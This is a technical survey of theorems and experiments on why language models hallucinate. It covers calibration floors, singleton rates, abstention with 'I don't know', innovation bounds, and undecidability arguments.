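Suppose 60% of the training documents state no arbitrary fact, 20% state a fact that appears once, and 20% state a fact that appears repeatedly. Of the documents a calibrated model then writes, about 60% state no arbitrary fact, 20% repeat a fact from the training text, and 20% make a new claim, nearly always a false one. If stating no arbitrary fact counts as declining, the model's coverage is 40%, its overall error rate is about 20%, and its selective risk is about 50%.

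If the model writes factless text in place of every new statement, coverage falls to 20% and the errors disappear. Almost no correct statements are lost, because so few of the new ones were true, whereas removing errors under Chow's rule also meant discarding many correct answers. The model now has a miscalibration of 20%, which is exactly enough to lower the theorem's floor to zero.

A model can hallucinate rarely and still predict text well. Kalai and Vempala point out that a program that only writes the word "yay" never hallucinates, though it predicts text terribly. A model that writes "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model hallucinates in less than 1% of its documents. Its prediction loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes, is higher than the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is small for a long document.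 The proof therefore has to assume calibration, since a low prediction loss is not enough.

Kalai and Vempala say their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can reduce it in post-training by giving up some calibration. They illustrate this with OpenAI's curves for GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice exam worsened after post-training. The theorem concerns a different kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version of the theorem that includes prompts and an explicit "I don't know" response.

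It is hard to check whether real base models are calibrated in the theorem's sense, because there are too many possible statements and wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found base models "remarkably calibrated" about the meaning of their answers on four sets of open-ended questions. It defines calibration by sampling answers to a question, so the finding makes Kalai and Vempala's premise more plausible but does not test it directly.

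### Facts outside the theorem

The theorem does not explain errors on systematic facts such as sums, whose rules a model can learn, or on facts that the training text repeats. Language models were notorious for inventing references to books and articles, but most real references appear many times, on authors' websites and in several indexes, so the missing mass for references should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these inventions may have other causes, such as a network too small to store all of its training text.

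The floor applies to each type of fact separately, so a calibrated model could have a high floor for facts about lunches and almost none for references. Partial patterns in the facts also weaken the floor. For example, if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits, and some unseen statements become much more likely to be true than others.

The theorem also does not cover mistakes in summaries of a given document. The model's input includes the source text, so a system can in principle check each claim against it and remove the false ones.

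### Breaking calibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the theorem's three main quantities are related. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example was a true record from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a movie, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can produce a false record by following a director's name with the genre and year of that director's other films.

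Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate by repeating some facts far more often than others before drawing 10,000 training examples. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Under the theorem's assumptions, a calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%. Miscalibration also rose, as the theorem would suggest. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it term by term, so their results support the direction of the relationship more than its exact size.

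They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving some training examples extra weight. In one set of bigram tests, counting about 6% of the examples twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every example twice had no effect, because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

Next, they fine-tuned four small language models from around 2019 on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again went with less hallucination. In one test with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained T5-small normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while the model's accuracy at completing known biographies stayed about the same. Without the repetition, that accuracy would have kept improving slowly.

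The best time for repetition depended on the type of network. Late repetition helped the two T5 models but increased hallucination in the two GPT-2 models, which, like most current chatbots, use only a decoder. Early repetition cut hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages helped none of the models. These results come from small models and artificial biographies, so they don't show how to train a large one.

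Miao and Kearns think the method works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it makes fewer uncertain statements. The model states familiar facts instead of learning to decline, and the researchers warn that it may bring up the repeated ones too often. Their results also call into question the common practice of removing duplicates from training data, which raises the singleton rate. But developers remove duplicates because too much repetition can make a model worse at handling new examples.

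### Whether giving up calibration is enough

The GPT-2 results suggest that miscalibration doesn't always help. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) identify a simpler property, innovation, that determines whether a model hallucinates in Kalai and Vempala's setting. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability it gives them.

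Since the training data contains only truths, every hallucination is an innovation. Conversely, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. A model that innovates gives some unseen statement a positive probability. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true and at most K of them are, so that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

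They also bounded the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

With 1,000 facts, a billion unseen statements and δ = 1%, at least 99.99% of the innovation rate is hallucination. A second bound holds with the higher probability 1 − K/|U|, but guarantees only that hallucination makes up at least 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate. Its proof considers the unseen statement to which the model gives the most probability. If that statement has more than 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, the bound is met, because the statement is almost certainly false. Otherwise, the K possible facts together have at most K/(K + 1) of the innovation rate, and the rest falls on false statements.

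Neither bound includes calibration, so giving up calibration is not enough to eliminate hallucination. A model avoids hallucination entirely only if it never innovates. Miscalibration lowers the error floor if it makes the model repeat known facts, and raises it if it makes the model produce more new statements. This could explain why late repetition had opposite effects on T5 and GPT-2, but Miao and Kearns did not report innovation rates.

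The bounds also need only the first half of the regularity assumption, that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With that half alone, Kalai and Vempala's floor weakens as the training text grows, and in the example with a billion unseen statements it vanishes at about 10,000 documents. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on the number of documents. More data still helps if it makes the model innovate less, but it doesn't make the remaining innovations less likely to be false.

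Their results give a much weaker bound when only the missing mass is known, not the innovation rate. With 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed error floor for a calibrated model is about 0.02%, and a miscalibration of the same size removes it. Under Kalai and Vempala's full assumptions, the floor is nearly 20%.

Das and Srivastava define a fact as any statement that the source can produce, and a hallucination as anything else. If the source never produces the words "I don't know", a model that writes them is hallucinating by definition. If abstentions are exempt, as text that states no facts is in Kalai and Vempala's version, the error floor is zero, because a model can repeat its training facts and otherwise decline.

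In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. They judged whether about 900 of the generated texts could be reviews, and asked four language models the same question. The share of texts judged implausible closely followed the innovation rate. However, this test measures whether a text is plausible, not whether its claims are true.

### When some new statements are true

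If new statements are almost never true, a model loses almost nothing by declining to make any of them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions essentially rule out discoveries. In science, however, known results make some untested claims much more plausible than others.

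They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. On average, a model that makes statements from the frontier produces between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true ones, or discoveries, for every false one. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, the range is 0.25 to 1.5. For a calibrated model and a large training set, the expected probability of a discovery is also limited to at most about β times the singleton rate, provided that the model doesn't group frontier statements with facts from its training data. With β = 0.6 and a singleton rate of 20%, the limit is 12%.

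Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a discovery when a model exactly reproduced a target from test data published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once consistently led to more discoveries, but the link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

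The frontier changes how much a model loses by declining. If every unseen statement has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, Chow's rule rejects them all at any reasonable threshold. If the frontier contains statements with chances between 0.2 and 0.6, a user who sets the threshold at 0.5 should accept some of them, and a model that only repeated its training facts would miss these.

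## 2025–2026: the same floor when "I don't know" counts as a valid answer

Kalai and Vempala's 2023 theorem concerns a model that writes without a question, and it does not treat an explicit "I don't know" as a separate kind of response. In Kalai and colleagues' version, the model answers questions, "I don't know" is a valid answer, and the training text may contain any number of abstentions, yet the error floor hardly changes. This result disproves what they call a natural conjecture, that base models invent facts because people rarely write that they don't know something. If that were true, error-free training text with plenty of abstentions might solve most of the problem.

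Kalai and colleagues number their main results Theorems 1 to 4 in the 2026 paper. They call the same results Corollary 1 and Theorems 1 to 3 in the 2025 preprint.

### From recognizing valid answers to giving them

The proof compares two tasks, giving a valid answer and recognizing one. Suppose the question is a person's birthday. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the errors are the 364 other dates. In the "is-it-valid" test, a classifier must label each response to a question as valid or invalid. Half of the cases come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half pair a question with one of its errors, picked at random.

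Any language model can serve as the classifier in this test, because it gives every response a probability. Let K be the smallest number of possible errors for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The classifier labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, and invalid otherwise. A model that has learned to spell does well on pairs such as "Greetings" and "Greatings", but training doesn't help with a birthday that the training text never mentions.

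In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said roughly that a model that can't distinguish valid from invalid will hallucinate. Vempala added that this can't be quite true, because a model could say "I don't know" all the time, so the exact theorem needs a term for how far the model departs from its training text.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

Call a response favored if the model gives it a probability above 1/K. Theorem 2 states that for any error-free source and any language model,

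error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − k/K − δ.

The error rate is the share of all responses that are errors, with abstentions counted as valid. The misclassification rate is the share of cases in the is-it-valid test that the model's classifier gets wrong. k is the largest number of valid responses to any question, so k/K is 2/364, or 0.55%, for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model and the source give the favored responses.

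For example, suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text and the source always gives a date when asked. A model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. No response exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The classifier therefore labels everything invalid, which misclassifies only the valid responses and gives a misclassification rate of 50%. The floor is 100% − 0.55%, or 99.45%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

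The proof treats favored and unfavored responses separately. Among favored responses, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Given a question, the model produces each of these errors with a probability above 1/K. In the test, each appears with that question with a probability of at most 1/(2K), because only half of the cases are errors and there are at least K errors to choose from. So the model's error rate on favored responses is at least twice the classifier's.

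Among unfavored responses, the classifier's mistakes are valid responses that it labels invalid. Let u be the share of the source's responses that the model does not favor. Half of the test comes from the source, so these mistakes make up u/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model gives unfavored responses at least u − δ of the time. For any question, at most k unfavored responses are valid, and the model gives each with probability at most 1/K, so valid ones account for at most k/K. The rest, at least u − δ − k/K, are errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

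Theorem 1 is the special case without questions, where k is the number of valid statements and K is the number of erroneous ones. Its δ can't exceed the miscalibration in the 2023 theorem, because δ is the difference for the favored set only, while that miscalibration is the largest difference over all sets of statements. The newer bound therefore requires a weaker kind of calibration.

The theorem applies whatever causes the misclassification, including a poorly suited model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models read text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and found the one D. Errors like this set a floor for a particular family of models, and a better model can go below it, whereas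 the floor from missing birthdays applies to every model trained on the text.

### The floor for birthdays

Theorem 3 covers arbitrary facts, whose right answers are random and unrelated to one another. Each question c appears with probability μ(c). The source answers it correctly with probability α(c) and otherwise responds "I don't know". The training text consists of N such exchanges. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. Abstentions count toward N but not as answers. As in the 2023 theorem, the singleton rate estimates the missing mass, which is now the probability that the next exchange answers a question the text never answered.

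The main step of the proof uses the fact that a model's output can't depend on a birthday missing from its training text. The proof can therefore treat the birthday as drawn at random after training, when the classifier has already labeled all 365 dates. Labeling a date invalid is a mistake only if that date is the right one. This has probability 1/365, and the right date makes up half of the test cases for that person, so the label adds 1/365 × 1/2 = 1/730 to the expected misclassification rate. Labeling a date valid is a mistake if the date is wrong, which has probability 364/365, and each wrong date makes up 1/364 of the other half, so this label also adds 1/730. The expected rate over all 365 dates is therefore exactly 1/2, whatever the labels are.

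If the source sometimes declines, the same argument applies to the share of exchanges in which it answers. Twice the misclassification rate is then at least about the missing mass, and with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The third term allows for sampling error. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that nearly reaches the floor, so no proof could raise it much. The table shows both limits for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration.

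| Training examples | Sampling term | No calibrated model errs less than | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | no floor | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The floor rises with N because chance has less effect in a larger sample, not because more text makes models worse. In practice, more text might also lower the singleton rate, which would lower the floor.

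Kalai and colleagues summarize the theorem as saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is slightly lower, at most 19.45% however large N is. It weights each question by how often it comes up, so it is not a share of people. A birthday that appears only in one obituary adds to the bound, unlike Einstein's, which appears in many places.

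### When the model must name a date

An example can show how much of this floor comes from missing knowledge and how much from having to match the text. Suppose 75% of birthday questions are about people whose birthdays appear in the training text, and the model has memorized all of those dates. The other 25% are about people whose birthdays never appear in the text.

If "I don't know" is not an allowed output, the model gets 364/365 of the second group wrong on average, or 24.9% of all questions, whether or not it is calibrated. Suppose the source always names a date too. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over the year has a δ of zero. A model that always guesses 1 January favors a date that is almost never right, so its δ is 24.9%, which is enough to cancel the floor in Theorem 2, but it makes just as many errors. Miscalibration removes the theorem's guarantee, but the model avoids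 these errors only if it is allowed to decline and does so.

Theorem 2 is also useless for questions with very few options. A true-or-false question has only one possible error, so k/K is at least 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. Theorem 4 covers multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no "I don't know", and it has no calibration term. If every question has at least C options, then

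error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × the lowest misclassification rate,

where the lowest rate is taken over all models of the same family and all classification thresholds.

In the supplement to the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove this by choosing the classification threshold at random between 0 and 1. The classifier then labels a response valid with the same probability that the model gives it. It therefore rejects the right answer with the probability that the model fails to give it, which is the model's error rate when it has no option to decline. Right answers make up half of the test, so rejecting them adds half of the error rate to the misclassification rate. Accepting wrong answers adds at most 1/(C − 1) times as much. Adding the two and rearranging gives the bound.

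The forcing condition is that a model that doesn't give the right answer must give a wrong one. This fails when the model may decline, because a low probability for the right answer may then mean a high probability of "I don't know".

For missing birthdays, the misclassification rate averages 1/2 at any threshold and C is 365, so the same proof gives an average error rate of at least 364/365, which is exactly the error rate of a blind guess. Kalai and colleagues also apply Theorem 4 to trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence starting with "He". Both openings end in "out of", so the model gives each completion the same probability after either one, and its error rate over the two sentences is at least 50%.

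### When the model may decline but must match its text

Now suppose the source responds "I don't know" to 20% of the questions about each person, and the model may do so too. The unknown group accounts for 25% of all questions, and the source answers 80% of those, so the missing mass is 20%.

The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct copies the source's probabilities for questions whose answers it has read. For every other question, it declines as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. Its δ is zero at any threshold. Unknown questions that it declines make up 5% of all questions, and those it guesses on make up 20%. Nearly all of these guesses are wrong, so the overall error rate is 19.9%.

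Allowing abstentions lowers the overall error rate from 24.9% to 19.9%, but the selective risk is still 24.9%. The model declines one question in five whether or not it has memorized the answer. It therefore withholds memorized answers to 15% of all questions and guesses on most of the questions it should decline. Abstentions in the training text reflect what its writers knew or chose to answer, not which facts are missing from the model's training data.

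For any pattern of abstentions in the text, the floor is about the singleton rate. The model still answers unknown questions as often as the source does. Copying the writers' abstentions would help more if they declined mostly when discussing obscure people, whose birthdays are also likely to be missing.

### When the model declines every unknown question

A modified version of this calibrated model always responds "I don't know" to questions the training text never answers, and is otherwise unchanged. It makes no errors, because every date it gives comes from an error-free text. The change increases δ, which can be calculated one question at a time.

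For a question that the text answers, the model has the same probabilities as the source, so the question adds nothing to δ. For a question c that the text never answers, "I don't know" has a probability of 1 and every date has a probability of 0, so the only favored response is "I don't know". The source gives that response with probability 1 − α(c). The difference between model and source is

1 − (1 − α(c)) = α(c).

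Weighting each question by how often it comes up and adding over all the questions that the text never answers gives

δ = Σ μ(c)α(c).

This sum is the probability that the next exchange answers a question the text never answered, which is the definition of the missing mass. So δ equals the missing mass exactly and the singleton rate approximately. By a lemma in the supplement, with 100 million examples, the missing mass and the singleton rate differ by at most 0.11 percentage points with 99% probability. Substituting this δ into Theorem 3 lowers the floor to zero or below, as it must for a model without errors.

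No other way of avoiding errors gives a much lower δ. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, Theorem 3 implies that any model without errors has a δ of at least 18.0%. If a model replaces only half of its guesses with abstentions, its error rate halves and δ rises to about 10%, so each percentage point of errors removed adds about one point to δ.

The table compares the policies. In the first two rows the source always names a date, and in the others it declines 20% of the time.

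| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must name a date, guesses evenly | 75.1% | 24.9% | 0% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Must name a date, always guesses 1 January | 75.1% | 24.9% | 0% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| Declines as often as the text | 60.1% | 19.9% | 20% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Also declines every unknown question | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Declines only unknown questions | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 35% |

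As in the 2023 setting, the model loses almost no correct answers when it stops guessing, only one for every 364 errors it avoids.

The policy in the last row is the most useful, and it has the highest δ of those that may decline. Under this policy, the model also stops copying the text's abstentions on the dates it has memorized, which adds another 15 points to δ. A user would see nothing wrong with the model's confidence, because it gives each date with a probability of 1 and is always right, which makes it perfectly calibrated in the sense that applies to classifiers. The quantity δ measures how far the model's responses differ from those in its training text, and a person who wants correct answers has no reason to object to that difference.

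The same arithmetic applies to questions whose answers are too hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues consider requests to decrypt a message without the key. Suppose the source always gives the right message, and the model's classifier can tell right decryptions from wrong ones at most 50.5% of the time. With a million possible messages, the model's error rate is at least 99% minus δ. Reading more decrypted messages doesn't help if the encryption is secure. A model that declines every such request makes no errors and has a δ of 100%, since the source never declines one.

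### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimizes a loss, the average of −log(probability) that the model gives to text from the source. Kalai and colleagues consider a simple adjustment to a trained model. Multiply the probability of every favored response by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities for each question add up to 1. At s = 1, the rate at which the loss changes with s is

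(how often the model gives favored responses) − (how often the source gives them).

The size of this difference is δ. If the model gives favored responses too often, slightly decreasing s lowers the loss, and if it gives them too rarely, slightly increasing s does. So δ must be zero at any point where no small change to s lowers the loss. This assumes that training gets close to such a point and that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

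A model that declines can incur a large penalty. Suppose it responds "I don't know" to an unknown birthday question 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the dates. If it gave the dates no probability, its loss would be infinite, because the source sometimes gives dates. If 20% of the source's responses are "I don't know", the calibrated model's loss is about 7.5 bits and the declining model's is about 12.1 bits. Pretraining therefore pushes the model back toward guessing, even though nearly all of the guesses are false.

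*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* applies similar reasoning to the meaning of answers. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, lowering that probability is an easy way to reduce the loss, so pretraining should teach the model to do it. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for those that reason step by step first. Tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters agreed with both predictions.

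δ is also easy to measure for a set of questions with a known K. An auditor can sample the training text and the model's responses, then compare the share of each sample that the model favors.

### What later training changes

Post-training replaces or supplements the goal of matching text, so δ no longer has to stay small. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred responses, systematically broke the calibration of the base models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared three instruction-tuned models with their base versions on five target distributions. Instruction tuning increased the average total variation distance from the target by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. Further training on ordinary text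 and code did not increase the distance. A version of the Qwen model trained on trillions of extra tokens, but no instructions, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model. The base models were also unreliable, and all of them failed on the two targets with five options.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of instruction-tuned models' miscalibration to the chat format. These models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies the same answer.

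None of these experiments measures δ, and higher miscalibration doesn't show that a model has learned to decline. The model could equally resemble the one that always guesses 1 January. Post-training has produced both behaviors. In the SimpleQA runs described earlier, o4-mini almost always answered, while GPT-5-mini declined most questions. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to how tests are scored.

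The theorems don't limit what post-training can achieve. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", and Vempala said in the talk that post-training could in principle reduce them to zero. But to decline only the unknown questions, a model must recognize which answers it has learned. Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint's announcement that this can be easier for a model that knows less. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in that language, while one that knows some Māori has to judge its confidence each time.

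### Idealizations

The theorems assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that the errors in real text should lead to even more false answers, so the floor would still hold. The zero-error result is less secure, because a model that declines every unknown question still repeats the falsehoods it has memorized.

Theorem 3 also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact, such as a fixed date format. According to Kalai and colleagues, several wordings per fact would probably mean more hallucinations. Several wordings of "I don't know" lower the bound instead, because each one counts as a valid response. Suppose there are 400 of them, and a model answers every unknown birthday question with one chosen at random. Each wording has a probability of 1/400, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so none of them passes it. If the source always names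 a date, δ and the error rate are then both zero. The theorem still holds, but only because k/K is now above 1 and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. The floor remains only if all abstentions are treated as a single response, as they are in the proof of Theorem 3.

A third assumption is that users ask each question as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it doesn't hold. That seems likely if users ask about unfamiliar things, but the error rate could also be lower. If users asked mostly about celebrities, the model would have read most of the answers, and the singleton rate of the text would overstate the error rate users see.

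The theory fits longer responses less well. A biography with one false date counts as an error, just like one that is false throughout. A careful writer might leave out the date and keep the rest, but the arbitrary-facts model allows only a complete answer or a complete abstention.

There is also little direct evidence on the part of the theorem that concerns abstentions. Kalai and colleagues cite the experiments of Miao and Kearns as broad support for the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. But the training texts in those experiments always stated the facts, so the share of abstentions never varied. Miao and Kearns tested recall with prompts such as the start of a sentence about someone's birthday, and scored only whether the most likely completion was right.

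Theorem 3 limits only models that get their facts from the training text. A model that can search the web may find the obituary with the missing date, and then it can answer without guessing. If the search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or abstain.

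## 2024–2026: questions no algorithm can settle, and how much can be answered without error

The floor for birthdays comes from information the model has never seen. But some questions contain everything needed to answer them, and still no program can answer them all. Suppose a user shows a model the text of a computer program and asks whether the program will ever stop. The text determines the answer. For example, a program that keeps adding 1 until it reaches exactly 100 will stop if it starts at 1, but will run forever if it starts at 101.

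### Computable functions and undecidable questions

A function assigns one output to every input. It is computable if some program finishes on every input and gives the right output, however much time and memory it needs. Addition is computable, and so is the behavior of any language model that always finishes its response and doesn't choose words at random.

A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no program answers all of them correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the standard example, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936.

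To see why, suppose that a program D always answered correctly whether a given program will stop. Somebody could then write a program P that runs D on P's own text, enters an endless loop if D answers that P will stop, and stops if D answers that P will run forever. D is wrong about P in both cases, so no such D exists.

Undecidability is a property of the whole family of questions. For any single program, either "always print yes" or "always print no" gives the right answer, though possibly nobody knows which. The proof also relies on D being forced to answer yes or no.

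### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) applied the same idea to training in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a formal world by a function f, which gives the only correct output for each input. A model is a computable function that changes as it learns from examples of f, and each version of it is called a state. The model hallucinates with respect to f if every state differs from f on at least one input. It avoids hallucination only if, after finitely many examples, it reaches a state that matches f on every input.

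They prove that for every computable model there is a computable f on which it hallucinates. The proof constructs f from the model's own outputs:

1. List the model's states in order: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on.
2. List all possible questions, and give question 1 to state 1, question 2 to state 2, and so on.
3. Let the correct answer to each question be something other than the output just obtained.

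In this invented example, the rule for step 3 is to add 1 to a number and to replace any other output with 7.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | **I don't know** | 3 |
| State 3 | 6 | 7 | **9** |
| Truth (f) | 5 | 7 | 10 |

Each state answers the question in its bold cell wrongly, and these cells lie on the diagonal that gives the argument its name. Each state has trained only on earlier questions, whose answers are already fixed, so the definition isn't circular. The function f is also computable, since a program can run the right state on a question and change the output.

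Xu and colleagues make every state err infinitely often by choosing a correct answer to question k that differs from the outputs of the first k states. State 3, for example, is wrong on question 3 and every later question. This is an extreme case, because each state is right on only finitely many questions.

The truth function depends on the model, and a different program can compute it without error. Xu and colleagues also prove that if a program can list a collection of computable functions that always give an output, then some model can learn any function in the collection from finitely many examples. For instance, the model can always use the first function on the list that fits the examples so far. The negative theorem therefore rules out a model that can learn every computable function, but not one that makes no errors in a particular field.

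### How the theorem counts "I don't know"

In the table, state 2 declines question 2. This counts as a hallucination under the theorem because f's answer is 7, and an abstention is correct only if f itself outputs "I don't know" for that question. A model that declines everything therefore hallucinates in nearly every world, even though it never states anything false.

Xu and colleagues treat abstention differently elsewhere in the paper. In their discussion, they limit the conclusion to "useful" models, which may decline any number of questions but must eventually answer one from outside their training data. They add that a model that never answers never hallucinates, a claim that conflicts with their formal definition. They also tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on an unfamiliar ordering of strings. When a question involved strings missing from the examples, they counted a consistent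 "unknown" as a success. All five models failed, in part because they answered "unknown" to one comparison and "true" to its reverse.

If abstentions are not errors, the theorem is much weaker, and shows only that any answer a model gives to an unseen question is wrong in some world. The same is true of a pocket calculator's answers, because some computable function matches addition everywhere except that it gives 12 for 3 + 8. To avoid errors in every world, a model would have to decline every question outside its training examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener's agreement strategy would do the same if its class contained all computable functions, because some of the functions that fit the examples would disagree on any new question. But a user needs the model to be right only in the actual world.

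In another proof in the paper, Xu and colleagues construct an ordering of strings, which could represent a ranking of movies, two strings at a time. They ask the model whether one new string comes before the other, then define the order so that its "yes" or "no" is wrong. The proof has no case for "I don't know", and a model that always gave that response would never state a false order.

Later papers repeat the broader conclusion. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* infers from the diagonal argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) argues from the halting problem that a model is "forced to guess or refuse" and therefore hallucinates on infinitely many programs. But only guesses can be false, so a model that refuses avoids these errors.

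### An answer table with a calculator

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, using the calculator with a fixed answer table described at the start as a counterexample. The calculator alone answers infinitely many questions, so an error-free system can answer more than a finite list of questions.

Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, this system hallucinates whenever it declines a question that has an answer. The two papers differ only on whether an abstention is a hallucination. Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem does not apply to models with external tools or databases, because it covers only models that learn about f from input-output examples. A calculator gives the model information about f in another way.

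### Infinitely many errors with a negligible probability

Even under the strict definition, the theorem doesn't show how often errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single truth function on which every computable model is wrong for infinitely many inputs. This function can't be computable, because a model that computed it would make no errors. They then prove that the probability of an error can still be made as small as desired.

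The two results are compatible because infinitely many questions can together make up a small share of what users ask. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it errs on only about one query in a million.

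The positive result has four conditions. Every question must have at least one acceptable response. The training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions. Every response in the training data must be acceptable, and there must be enough examples. To know in advance how many examples are enough, a developer also needs a lower bound on the share of questions up to each length. The theorem requires no assumptions about grammar, and it holds even if the truth function is uncomputable.

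The proof uses a program that memorizes its training examples. It repeats the stored response to any question it has seen and otherwise outputs an empty string. With enough examples, it will have seen nearly every question that comes up. Suzuki and colleagues make no exception for the empty string when counting errors. If it counts as an abstention instead, the program never errs, and the theorem guarantees nearly full coverage. The share of questions left unanswered is the missing mass.

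The required number of examples can be enormous. Suppose questions use an alphabet of 27 characters and at least 99.5% of them have 20 characters or fewer. The formula then requires about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples to guarantee, with 99% probability, an error rate below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, the number of examples every learner needs grows exponentially with question length. They don't offer these numbers as estimates for real models, which can use regularities in language that the theorem doesn't account for.

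Suzuki and colleagues conclude that practical problems with hallucination come from the data or the algorithm, not from the diagonal argument. They are right that the diagonal argument sets no error floor above zero for a fixed distribution of questions. But with realistic amounts of text, the missing mass can remain large, and a base model that matches its text is still subject to the statistical floor on errors about unseen facts.

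### Soundness, coverage and separating sets

A program can avoid errors by giving only memorized answers, but this leaves open how much any program could answer without error. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies this limit for questions of the form "Is x in the set S?", where x is a whole number. Since a number can encode a text or a program, the halting problem has this form too.

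The system must always finish and output Yes, No or Abstain. It is sound if every Yes and every No is correct, and it covers a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to each of them. If abstaining is not allowed and S is not computable, no system can be sound, because a sound system would compute S. If abstaining is allowed, the question is which sets a sound system can cover.

The answer depends on whether a program can separate two sets, A and B, that have no members in common. A set separates A from B if it contains all of A and none of B. For example, the even numbers separate the multiples of 4 from the odd numbers. A number in neither A nor B, such as 6, may be inside or outside the separating set. Two sets are computably inseparable if no computable set separates them. Logicians also use the older term "recursively inseparable", as in *Recursive inseparability of classical theories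 of a binary predicate and non-classical logics* (2025).

Suppose a system answers Yes to every question in A and No to every question in B, and gives any response to other questions. The questions it answers Yes to include all of A and none of B, so they form a separating set. If the system is a program that always finishes, this set is computable, because running the program on a question shows whether the question is in the set. So no such program can exist if A and B are computably inseparable.

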